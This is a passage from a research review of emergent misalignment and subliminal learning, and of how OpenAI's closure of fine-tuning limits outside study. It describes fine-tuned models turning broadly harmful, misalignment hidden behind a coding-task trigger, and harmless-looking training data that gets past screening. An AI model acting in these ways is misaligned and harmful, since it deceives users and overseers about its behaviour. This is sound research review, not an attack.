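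To measure harmfulness, they sent each model 320 provocative prompts, collected ten answers to each and kept only the most harmful one. They also asked the models about themselves in four ways. In the least direct, a model had to answer an unrelated question in one language if it was harmless and in another if it was harmful.

On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness was 0.07 in the original models. It rose to 0.71 after the trivia training and 0.39 after training on insecure code. The second round of training lowered it to 0.43 and 0.24, respectively. The models' ratings of their own misalignment followed the same pattern, rising from 0.04 to 0.53 and falling to 0.19. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79.

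That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks that the models have insight into their own behaviour. The models fall into three groups (original, misaligned and retrained), and self-ratings that only distinguished between the groups would still produce a high correlation. Keeping the worst of ten answers also raises the harmfulness scores considerably. If each answer has a 5 per cent chance of being harmful, about 40 per cent of prompts will produce at least one harmful answer in ten. A model that has taken on a villain's character may also call itself harmful because that fits the character, without knowing how it behaves.

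The comparison between sizes is also hard to interpret. After the trivia training, GPT-4.1 scored 0.80 for harmfulness, nano 0.73 and mini 0.60. After the insecure code training, mini scored highest. The researchers trained nano with a much lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), so its results may reflect that setting as well as its size. Even so, the service let an academic group compare three sizes of the same closed model, which researchers outside the laboratories can rarely do.

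*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code mixed with examples of good behaviour. They seemed aligned when asked ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers when an instruction at the start of the conversation presented the task as coding. This happened more often when the mixture contained more insecure code. The team found the same pattern in the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1. If Betley's training file had contained many ordinary conversations, he might have found no misalignment by asking about humans and AIs.

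### What OpenAI's own researchers could do

In June 2025, four months after Truthful AI's paper, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues). The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same kind of data as the outside teams, but they could also use versions of the model that no customer had and examine their internal workings.

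When the original paper appeared, several people quoted by thezvi suspected that training on insecure code was reversing OpenAI's safety training. On this account, the model had learned both to write secure code and to avoid harmful advice, and undoing the first also undid the second. Wang and colleagues could test this on a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which had never been through safety training. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Evans's team had meanwhile found the effect in base models, which is also evidence against this explanation.

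Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-family models with different amounts of pretraining. The smallest gave incoherent answers after any fine-tuning. Among the rest, misalignment generally increased with the computing power used in pretraining. This is stronger evidence about size than outsiders can get by comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini, because they don't know how else those models differ.

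A third set of experiments used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model. The researchers rewarded it for giving incorrect advice or insecure code, rather than showing it bad answers to imitate. It became misaligned too. The researchers could read its full reasoning, in which it sometimes adopted another character, including a "bad boy persona".

To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into simpler parts. If *x* is the list of values inside the model at one point in a text, the autoencoder approximates it as

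*x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Each *d*ᵢ is a fixed direction called a feature, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Only a few of the 2.1 million features are active at once, and people can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most.

The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had increased their average activity. They then tested the top features by adding a multiple of *d*ᵢ to the values inside the original model, or subtracting it from those inside a misaligned one. The feature with the strongest effect responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. These results are much better evidence that the feature causes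 misalignment than a correlation would be, although strong changes to the values also made some answers incoherent.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to zero.

An outside team could do the fine-tuning and retraining through the service, but the tests on the helpful-only models and GPT-4o's internal values required access that only OpenAI had. OpenAI suggested that other researchers might use the open-weight models from the Imperial College study. Costa and Vicente faced the same limit. They gave questionnaires to all four of their models, but could only examine the internal values of an open one, Qwen3-235B. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't get copies of GPT-4o saved during training. They tried a lower learning rate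 instead, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment but didn't reveal when it had appeared.

### OpenAI's closure of the service

OpenAI announced the closure on 7 May 2026. The dates below come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products due to be retired, as it stood in early August.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
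| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
| 23 October 2026 | OpenAI removes several older models and their fine-tuned versions, including those based on GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer train new models |
| No general date | Other fine-tuned models stop working when OpenAI retires the model they are based on |

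New research groups have had no access since May, unless they can work with an organisation that still has it. The rule about recent use also suits businesses better than researchers, because a company with a fine-tuned model in a product uses it every day, while a research group may not use its models for months after finishing a paper. The notice mentions no exemption for research.

Some forms of fine-tuning will end before January. Users in OpenAI's forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that o4-mini was the only model open to reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model on scores for its answers instead of on example answers. If they are right, outsiders will lose that option when OpenAI retires o4-mini on 23 October. After that date, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the GPT-4.1 nano part of the Stuttgart study, or the original team's comparison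 with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

OpenAI never gives customers the weights of their fine-tuned models, so they can save only the training data and the models' answers. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Schreiber and Goldstein used, were not yet on the list of retirements, so researchers who have fine-tuned these models can keep asking them questions for now. It would make sense for them to collect far more answers than they currently need, since the extra answers may help with questions that later researchers think of.

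The service had already fallen behind OpenAI's newest models. According to a forum reply of 22 April 2026, reposted as *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), the GPT-5 family was not open to fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 was then a year old. The reply also stated that OpenAI was not removing fine-tuning itself, but the company announced its removal 15 days later. Outsiders doing exploratory research had therefore lost this form of access to the strongest models well before the closure.

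Researchers may still have other ways to fine-tune closed models. OpenAI's notice is about its own platform and doesn't mention Microsoft's cloud, where customers have also fine-tuned GPT-4o. Another developer's fine-tuning service could replace OpenAI's for this kind of research only if its model were capable enough to show the behaviour and the developer accepted unusual training data. If a model could be fine-tuned only on small files, researchers might not have seen emergent misalignment at all.

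### Reasons for the closure and the case for vetted access

OpenAI gives no reason for closing the service in its notice or in the part of its email that a customer copied into *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Customers on the forum guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money or needed the computing power elsewhere. Tessl, which sells tools for AI coding, suggests that newer models follow instructions well enough to make fine-tuning less necessary, but also points out that OpenAI was recommending fine-tuning to businesses as recently as 2025. Closing the service makes commercial sense if most customers can now get what they want with a prompt, but prompting is no substitute for researchers who study the effects of training.

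Misuse is a separate concern, though no direct evidence shows that it led to the closure. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta that people who can keep training a released model can undo much of its alignment. Emergent misalignment makes this harder to prevent because the training data can look fairly harmless. A developer that screens files for dangerous content could easily approve a set of wrong trivia answers. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which ordinary fine-tuning on benign data made models somewhat more likely to give harmful responses.

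To be confident in a fine-tuned model, a developer would have to test the model as well as the training file, and it might have to do this for thousands of customers. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company because its revised safety framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. The cost of such tests could lead a developer to close a service that anyone can use.

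The risk of misuse is a weaker reason to refuse fine-tuning access to a few researchers whom the developer has checked than to refuse it to the general public. The developer keeps the weights, so it can restrict a fine-tuned model to the approved team, record how they use it and delete it afterwards. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A researcher studying misalignment also does not need to release the misaligned model.

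Developers have already relaxed some safeguards for outsiders they trust. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in early summer 2025 with some of the safeguards outside the models switched off. This is only a partial precedent for fine-tuning access, because the exercise tested existing models and because two large companies can negotiate terms that a doctoral student can't. A vetting scheme would also need staff, though the customers it served would bring in little money.

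The rules of such a scheme would affect what researchers could find. Betley's experiment tested whether a model knows that it writes insecure code. In an application written in advance, he would have described that question and not mentioned enslaving humans. If approval covered only the stated purpose, he would have needed new permission to investigate further once the model rated itself 40 out of 100. Checking the researcher and limiting who can use the trained model would address most of the misuse concern without requiring advance approval for every question.

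## Open-weight models and the hardware they need

Researchers who lose OpenAI's service can still fine-tune open-weight models. No company checks their training data or can retire the models. But they need hardware, and how much depends heavily on the model's size and the training method.

### What the weights allow

A researcher who has the weights controls the whole training process, including which parameters to update, how large to make each step and what to reward. They can also save a copy of the model every few steps and test each one. Schreiber and Goldstein want companies that sell fine-tuning to offer such copies too.

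Researchers can also read and change a model's activations, the values the network computes as it processes an input. If a fine-tuned model behaves oddly, they can copy its activations into the original model, one layer at a time, and see which ones reproduce the odd behaviour.

A downloaded file also stays the same, so another team can run the same model years later with the same settings, though differences in hardware and software may change individual answers slightly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists replication among the benefits of open weights, but acknowledges that nobody can repeat a model's original training without its data and code. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and so has an interest in arguing for them.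 It treats the permanence that helps replication as a risk, because a developer can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

### How LoRA works

LoRA adds a correction to the frozen weights, which it builds from two small matrices. For one weight matrix in the network, the result is

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

*W*₀ holds the original weights and has *d* rows and *k* columns. *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, so their product has the same shape as *W*₀. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, which together form an adapter. The researcher chooses the rank *r* and a factor *α* that scales the adapter's effect.

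The rank limits how complicated the correction can be. At rank 1, *A* is a single row and *B* a single column, so the adapter measures how far the layer's input points in one direction and adds a fixed vector to the layer's output, scaled by that amount. An adapter of rank *r* can do this for at most *r* independent directions.

The open model Qwen2.5-7B has a width of 3,584, and a square matrix of that width contains 12.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter for the matrix has about 57,000, or 0.45 per cent as many. Even a rank-512 adapter has only 29 per cent as many as the matrix.

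Researchers usually choose LoRA because it can teach a model the same task with fewer computing resources. Exploratory researchers also want to know what else the training changes, and two studies from 2026 suggest that this can depend on the training method.

### Subliminal learning and the choice of rank

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, one model passes a trait to another through training data that does not mention the trait. The team told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers then often named the same animal as its favourite. The effect was strong and consistent in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which the team trained through OpenAI's service, but inconsistent in open models.

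In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied open models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B. A teacher model wrote 10,000 number sequences for each dataset, and a filter removed any that contained anything other than numbers and separators. The researchers trained student models on the sequences at ten LoRA ranks. They asked each student about its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each, and counted the answers that named the target animal. For most settings, they repeated the procedure with six separately generated datasets.

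The table shows the percentage of answers that named the animal.

| Rank | Wolf | Cat | Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.9 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 15.4 | 10.3 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 39.0 | 22.8 |
| 32 | 50.4 | 12.3 | 21.1 |
| 128 | 37.1 | 1.4 | 71.9 |
| 512 | 10.3 | 1.8 | 6.5 |

Each preference rose and then fell as the rank increased, but the peaks were at different ranks. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues had trained their open models at rank 8, which suits cats, and found the effect for only four animals. Nief and colleagues found it for several more by raising the rank. Someone who had tried only wolves at rank 4, where 9.1 per cent of answers named a wolf, would have concluded that the training had no effect.

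The effect also depends on the system prompt, the instruction that comes before a conversation. The researchers trained and tested the students in the table with Qwen's default prompt, which tells the model that it is Qwen. When they tested the rank-32 wolf student without a system prompt, the rate fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent. When they trained and tested with a prompt that told the model it was ChatGPT, the rate peaked at 97.9 per cent, at rank 8.

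Because the researchers had the weights, they could trace the source of this dependence. They switched the adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and most of the effect remained. When they switched it off at that word and left it on everywhere else, very little of the effect remained. The student had apparently learned to produce numbers like the teacher's partly by changing how it processes its own name.

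The claim that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA still needs more support. Nief and colleagues set *α* equal to *r*, which kept the scaling factor *α*/*r* at 1. An adapter of higher rank then usually changes the model more at each step, because more columns move at once. Some of the effect's rise and fall across ranks may come from these larger steps. The paper lists one learning rate and no separate one for full fine-tuning, so a sweep that tunes the learning rate for each method would be a useful check.

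The comparison with the untrained model is also imperfect. At ranks 1 and 2, only about 1 per cent of answers named a wolf, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a better control, a student trained on data from a teacher with no favourite animal, and finds that such students' preferences can also shift. It also reports weaker effects in open models. Training on number sequences raised the probability of the teacher's animal by an average of 3.0 points, although training on written-out reasoning raised it by 13.3 points in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model.

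Nief and colleagues found almost no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1 8B. They also warn that counting how often a student model names the expected animal can mislead, since student models trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves often chose the wolverine. They tested only some combinations of prompt, rank and training settings, and expect other researchers to find more subliminal learning by testing different ones.

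### Insecure code under two training methods

*Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes a similar dependence for emergent misalignment. The two Oxford researchers noticed an exception to earlier studies, which had produced it with full fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure-code examples from the original experiment, once with a rank-32 adapter and once with full fine-tuning, using the same prompt format and starting weights. They asked both models the eight questions that Truthful AI had selected and collected 800 answers from each. Another open model judged the answers, and agreed with GPT-4o on 97.8 per cent of a sample.

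After LoRA, 3.4 per cent of the answers were coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning. Training on secure code gave rates near zero with either method. The contrast persisted when the researchers repeated the training with four random seeds, and it also appeared in the base model.

They then varied the rank, with one run at each. Misaligned answers fell from 10.4 per cent at rank 1 to 7.4 at rank 8, 5.1 at rank 32 and 1.3 at rank 64. Rank 32 had given 3.4 per cent in the main comparison, so small differences between single runs mean little.

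A model trained on code often answers ordinary questions with more code, which could hide misalignment. The models wrote much less prose at higher ranks. But when the researchers counted only coherent prose, misalignment still fell from 15.8 per cent at rank 1 to 3.1 per cent at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, misalignment never exceeded 1.6 per cent of coherent prose across the several learning rates they tried, with up to three passes over the data.

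Drake and Eberstadt attribute the contrast to the limits of a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which can't easily learn to write insecure code as a separate skill. Training therefore strengthens a villain-like character that the model already contains. Full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn the narrow skill without strengthening that character. As evidence, they estimated a direction in the model's activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. LoRA training on insecure code moved the model towards misalignment along this direction, while full fine-tuning moved it slightly away.

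Several results limit how far this finding generalises. Full fine-tuning of the same model on bad medical advice made about 22 per cent of its answers misaligned, so full fine-tuning does not generally protect against misalignment. When trained on insecure code, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers at most about 2 per cent of the time at every rank. Google's Gemma-2-27B learned to write more insecure code but gave misaligned answers in only 1.7 per cent of cases, against 0.5 per cent for the comparison, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

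The most important counterexample is GPT-4o. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the OpenAI team that studied emergent misalignment used full fine-tuning throughout, and insecure code still misaligned the model. Drake and Eberstadt respond that how close a dataset is to general misbehaviour depends on the model. In their explanation, bad medical advice is close, so any training method produces general misbehaviour, while insecure code may be close for GPT-4o and far for Qwen2.5-32B. They call this a hypothesis because nobody outside OpenAI can measure the distance in GPT-4o.

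An explanation that allows the distance to differ from model to model is hard to refute unless someone can measure that distance in advance. Drake and Eberstadt admit that their direct measure is weak. They also tried an indirect measure, based on how much a shift along the misalignment direction changes the model's error on the training data. This measure put four datasets in the right order, from insecure code through extreme sports and risky financial advice to bad medical advice. A random ordering would be right one time in 24, and they trained most of these models only once, so the result is suggestive at best.

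When the researchers pushed Qwen2.5-7B away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from 24 to 50 per cent. This would have been very hard to predict, since one might expect the push to reduce the harm. The increase appeared in all three repetitions, while pushing in random directions gave shares of 15.5 to 19.4 per cent. The researchers think that training compensated for the push by strengthening the character even more. Only someone who can edit a model's activations during training can run such an experiment.

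### What this means for findings on closed models

OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains a customer's model, so nobody outside the company knows whether it updates all the weights or trains an adapter. Costa and Vicente describe the service as updating all the weights. Drake and Eberstadt suspect that commercial services mostly use adapters, because full fine-tuning costs too much at that scale. Nief and colleagues say only that the method is undisclosed, and limit their study to open models for that reason.

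Whether OpenAI fine-tunes its models with adapters or by updating every weight matters a great deal for subliminal learning. If it uses adapters, the strong effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could be the same artefact that Nief and colleagues describe, produced at a rank that favours it. If it updates every weight, the effect also occurs under full fine-tuning in those models, and the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is too sweeping. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its method and, if it uses adapters, their rank.

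The evidence for emergent misalignment is stronger, because OpenAI's own team produced it in GPT-4o with full fine-tuning. The original finding therefore doesn't depend on LoRA, although LoRA may affect how strong the misalignment is.

An effect that occurs only under LoRA could still harm people. Companies often use LoRA to adapt a model for their own product because it is cheap, and Drake and Eberstadt point out that the cheaper method was the riskier one in their main comparison. The dependence on method mainly changes what researchers can claim. They can say that training a particular model on particular data with a particular method has an effect, but they need more evidence to say that the data alone cause it.

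Agreement between studies of open models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them share training settings. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* trains eight open models on thirteen datasets, using rank 32, *α* = 64 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions whether emergent misalignment is robust, uses the same three settings for one of its two adapters, and so do Drake and Eberstadt. Truthful AI had also used rank 32 on its open model. Shared settings make results easier to compare, but an effect that exists only near rank 32 would appear in all of these studies and so look universal.

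Failure to reproduce a closed-model finding on an open model is weak evidence against the finding, because the researcher may have picked the wrong rank, the wrong system prompt or a model that is too small.

### How much memory a model needs

Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. A GPU must hold the model in its own memory, or share it with other GPUs. If the model has *P* parameters and each needs *b* bytes, the memory is

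*M* = *bP*

To run a model, developers typically store each parameter in 2 bytes. A model with 32 billion parameters therefore needs 64 GB and fits on one 80 GB GPU, such as Nvidia's H100.

Full fine-tuning usually needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The weight takes 2 bytes, and the gradient, which is used to update it, takes another 2. The training program also keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients, at 4 bytes each. A 32-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 512 GB, plus memory for the activations stored during each step.

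Drake and Eberstadt could use at most eight H100s at once, with 640 GB of memory in total. They report that the largest model they could manage had 32 billion parameters. The next largest model in the Qwen2.5 family has about 72 billion and would have needed roughly 1,150 GB.

The table gives the same sums for other sizes. The GPU counts are minimums for 80 GB chips and leave no room for activations.

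| Parameters | Memory to load | GPUs | Memory for full fine-tuning | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 1 | 112 GB | 2 |
| 14 billion | 28 GB | 1 | 224 GB | 3 |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 1 | 512 GB | 7 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 1,120 GB | 14 |
| 235 billion | 470 GB | 6 | 3,760 GB | 47 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 | 16,000 GB | 200 |

GPUs often come in servers of eight, so just loading a trillion-parameter model takes four servers. Storing each weight in half a byte would shrink the model to 500 GB, which fits on one server, with some loss of accuracy. Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. This saves a lot of calculation, but the memory still has to hold every parameter.

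LoRA avoids most of the extra memory. A rank-32 adapter for every layer of Qwen2.5-32B has about 270 million parameters. At 16 bytes each, they add only about 4 GB to the 64 GB of frozen weights. Drake and Eberstadt trained their adapters on a single desktop GPU.

### How long training takes and what it costs

Calculation is a much smaller obstacle than memory when the training file is small. Full fine-tuning takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token. If the 6,000 insecure-code examples have 500 tokens each, one pass over them with a 32-billion-parameter model takes

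6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the training in 24 minutes, and eight would finish in three. The researcher needs eight GPUs for their memory, but the training uses them only briefly. Loading the model and collecting answers often take longer than the training.

At an illustrative $2.50 per GPU-hour, renting eight GPUs for two hours costs $40. Renting 200 for two hours costs $1,000, as much as a typical grant of API credits, and produces one fine-tuned model with no control. A researcher would also have to rent a cluster of that size for only two hours and get the training software to work across it. Serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which keeps out most academics and leads Tse and colleagues to expect that mainly well-resourced groups will misuse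 the models.

Small models are far cheaper to study. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each run took 20 to 75 minutes on one high-end GPU, which would cost about $1 to $3 at the same price.

This let the team, at Carnegie Mellon University, train a separate model on each of 12 combinations of subject (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summaries). They wrote harmful training data for each combination. At 75 minutes each, 12 such runs take 15 hours. Misalignment spread more readily to a new subject than to a new kind of task. For example, a model trained to give harmful medical advice also tended to give harmful financial advice.

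They then used misaligned models as teachers. In the standard method, the student imitates the teacher's answers. In a second, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. In a third, the student writes its own answers and the teacher only scores the tokens the student chose. A filter removed visibly misaligned answers before the first two kinds of training.

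In one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, the original model gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned teacher models did so 83.3 per cent of the time. The rate was 57.6 per cent for student models trained to imitate the teachers' answers, 71.5 per cent for students trained to match all the teachers' token probabilities, and 67.2 per cent for students trained by having the teachers score their own answers. The last two methods require the teacher's token probabilities, which a closed service may not reveal for a fine-tuned model.

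The filter may have missed answers that were only slightly harmful, in which case the students learned partly from ordinary bad advice. A test with mathematics problems makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The students trained on the correct published solutions and took only the probabilities from the misaligned teacher, yet 21.8 per cent of their later answers were misaligned. The solutions contained no advice, so the probabilities must have caused most of the change, though the change was much smaller than with ordinary prompts.

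The team also pretrained a very small network on an artificial language so that they could control its training data from the start. Later misalignment on the hardest task spread about twice as widely when all of the pretraining data, rather than about a third, consisted of answers they had labelled misaligned. An experiment with an artificial language can't show what harmful text does to a real model, but few outside teams could vary the pretraining of anything larger.

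Even cheap runs become expensive when a study needs thousands of them. Nief and colleagues used one GPU at a time, and an average experiment took just under an hour, including writing the data and testing the student. They ran about 10,000 experiments and estimate the total at 12,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $30,000 at the illustrative price. A researcher with $1,000 could have run about 330 of them, enough to test ten ranks, three animals and six datasets for each, but not to follow up much of what they found.

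### Renting the training of open models

Researchers without GPUs can pay to train an open model on a company's GPUs. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, launched such a service, Tinker, in October 2025. The user writes the training program on an ordinary computer and calls a few basic functions, which calculate gradients, update the adapter and sample answers. Thinking Machines runs these functions on its own GPUs. The user controls the data, the order of the examples and the measure of success, including rewards for reinforcement learning, and doesn't have to split the model across machines.

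Tinker started with models from the Qwen and Llama families, including one with 235 billion parameters. By December 2025 it also offered Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion. Unlike OpenAI's customers, Tinker's users can download the adapters they train and run them elsewhere, so they can keep their results if the service closes.

Tinker charges by the token, at rates that depend on the model. At an illustrative $3 per million training tokens, one pass over the 3 million tokens of insecure code costs $9. Schreiber and Goldstein's design, with 12 models and four runs of each, would cost $432 at that rate, plus the cost of generating the models' answers. In October 2025, Thinking Machines announced research grants starting at $5,000 in credits. That would pay for about 550 of the $9 runs, compared with five runs on a rented cluster of 200 GPUs.

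The low price depends partly on LoRA, because many customers' adapters can share one copy of the frozen model. Tinker doesn't offer full fine-tuning, so nobody could use it for the comparison that Drake and Eberstadt made. Some other companies, such as Together AI, also sell full fine-tuning of certain open models. Nief and colleagues cite John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines, who found that a model can learn its task as well with LoRA as with full fine-tuning if the training set isn't too large for the adapter. That finding doesn't show that the two methods have the same side effects, and the company has a commercial interest in the comparison.

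Hosted services also reveal less about a model than its weights do. Tinker returns token probabilities, which are enough for the method in which a teacher model scores a student's own answers, but it does not return activations. A researcher could use Tinker to find an odd behaviour and then download the adapter to study the cause, but studying it would require enough GPUs to load the whole model.

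### How well open models stand in for closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a behaviour depends only on general ability, researchers would not have to wait long to study it in an open model.

The practical gap is wider for most academics because the largest open models are the hardest to run. Eight 80 GB GPUs can hold a model of up to 320 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, but they can fully fine-tune a model of at most 40 billion, and that leaves no memory for activations. Nief and colleagues worked with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and Askin and colleagues went up to 14 billion. Models of these sizes are much more than four months behind the frontier.

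Whether a behaviour appears at all can depend on the model's size. Across the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, size and the severity of emergent misalignment had a correlation of 0.67, so size would account for a little under half of the variation. But only DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the effect consistently, so something else about those families may also contribute. Drake and Eberstadt cite one study in which the effect grew with size in Qwen and Llama but not in Gemma, and another in which it shrank with size in Gemma. Results from a small model can therefore understate or overstate the effect in a larger one.

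Differences in training are harder to allow for. Qwen2.5-7B showed strong subliminal learning, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost the same size, showed almost none. Results also depend on the format of the conversation. One of Drake and Eberstadt's models gave misaligned answers 4.8 per cent of the time in the plain format used for training and 2.1 per cent in Qwen's normal chat format. Open models of similar size can differ so much that no single one can represent GPT-4o or Claude, and a researcher would do better to test several families than to run one model many more times.

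Open models are better suited to explaining a finding than to showing that it applies to closed ones. With emergent misalignment, researchers used open models to vary the training method, look inside the network and test possible causes of what others had seen in GPT-4o. Testing whether a fine-tuning effect found in an open model also occurs in a closed one requires a closed model that outsiders can train. Someone who discovers a strange effect of this kind in 2027 may be unable to check for it in OpenAI's models unless OpenAI, or a company that hosts its models, lets them fine-tune one.

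## Base models and experiments on earlier stages of training

Open weights let a researcher look for the cause of a behaviour inside a finished model. To find out when the model acquired the behaviour, the researcher needs copies from earlier in training, and the base model is the most useful of these. If the base model already shows the behaviour, the behaviour came from the pretraining text. If only the assistant shows it, post-training produced it or at least brought it out.

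Researchers usually question a base model by writing the opening of a document, such as the first lines of an interview, and letting the model reply. The reply depends heavily on the kind of document the opening resembles, so a fair comparison gives the base model and the assistant the same opening.

### Emergent misalignment before assistant training

The helpful-only GPT-4o in OpenAI's experiment was still an assistant. OpenAI had filtered the refusals out of its post-training data and then rewarded it for answering every query. Even before fine-tuning on bad advice, it scored 7 per cent for misalignment, which Wang and colleagues attributed to a few narrow problems such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Researchers need a base model to test whether the effect of fine-tuning on bad advice depends on the model already being an assistant.

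A complete test compares four fine-tuned models. Let *B*₁ be the rate of misaligned answers from a base model trained on insecure code, and *B*₀ the rate from the same base model trained on secure code. *A*₁ and *A*₀ are the same two rates for the assistant. The contribution of post-training is then

*D* = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀)

Training both a base model and an assistant on insecure code can show whether the effect needs post-training. It does if the assistant changes a lot and the base model barely changes. If both change by about the same amount, it doesn't. Each model also has to be compared with a copy trained on secure code, because a base model has no settled good behaviour and may give some alarming answers whatever its training.

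Truthful AI made this kind of comparison within two months of its first paper. Base models trained on insecure code answered ordinary questions with more code, so the team put each question inside a prompt that looked like one of the coding tasks. In that format the base models were misaligned too, and Evans reported that they were more misaligned than assistants tested the same way. The gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models also appeared earlier in training for base models, although he didn't know how robust that result was.

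Evans gave no rates for the base models in his talk, so the size of *D* is unknown. His result still counts against a popular explanation called the Waluigi effect, in which training a model to play a well-behaved character makes the opposite character easier to bring out, because base models have had no such training. However, the coding format made every model more misaligned, so the comparison is better evidence about questions that resemble the training data than about ordinary conversation.

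Fine-tuning may instead make the model forget its post-training and return to the base model's behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misaligned models directly with the pretrained model. They trained LoRA adapters for two 32-billion-parameter Qwen assistants on several narrow datasets and collected 50 or 100 answers to each test question. If forgetting fully explained the misalignment, the misaligned models should do badly on the same questions as the base model.

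The base model's harmlessness scores only weakly predicted those of the misaligned models. On the two larger sets, of 320 and 1,414 questions, the average correlation was 0.30, so the base model's scores account for about 9 per cent of the variation. Even that may overstate the link, because some questions probably invite harmful answers from any model. Zhang and colleagues could predict between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation from the activations that each question produced before fine-tuning, in either the base model or the original assistant. Which questions draw harmful answers from the misaligned models therefore seems to depend partly on pretraining and partly on the fine-tuning data.

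They also cite a 2026 paper by Betley and colleagues that reports the effect in a pretrained model. Drake and Eberstadt found it in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B after LoRA training. There is now fairly good evidence that emergent misalignment doesn't require an assistant, but none of it shows which pretraining text is responsible.

### How outsiders lost access to closed base models

OpenAI used to sell base models to anyone with an API account. The four original GPT-3 models were ada, babbage, curie and davinci, and the largest, davinci, cost $20 per million tokens. OpenAI closed all four on 4 January 2024 and replaced them with two newer base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. In March 2023, it had given users only three days' notice that it was closing another base model, code-davinci-002. The list of retirements also gives a closing date in January 2024 for that model, so some users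 presumably kept access in between.

Access to the replacements then shrank in steps. OpenAI stopped new fine-tuning of davinci-002 and babbage-002 on 28 October 2024, and Microsoft retired both from its cloud on 27 January 2025. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would remove them from its own API on 28 September 2026. It recommended GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5 mini instead, but these are assistants and no use to someone who needs a base model. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI had taken both models off its list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that it removed them as planned.

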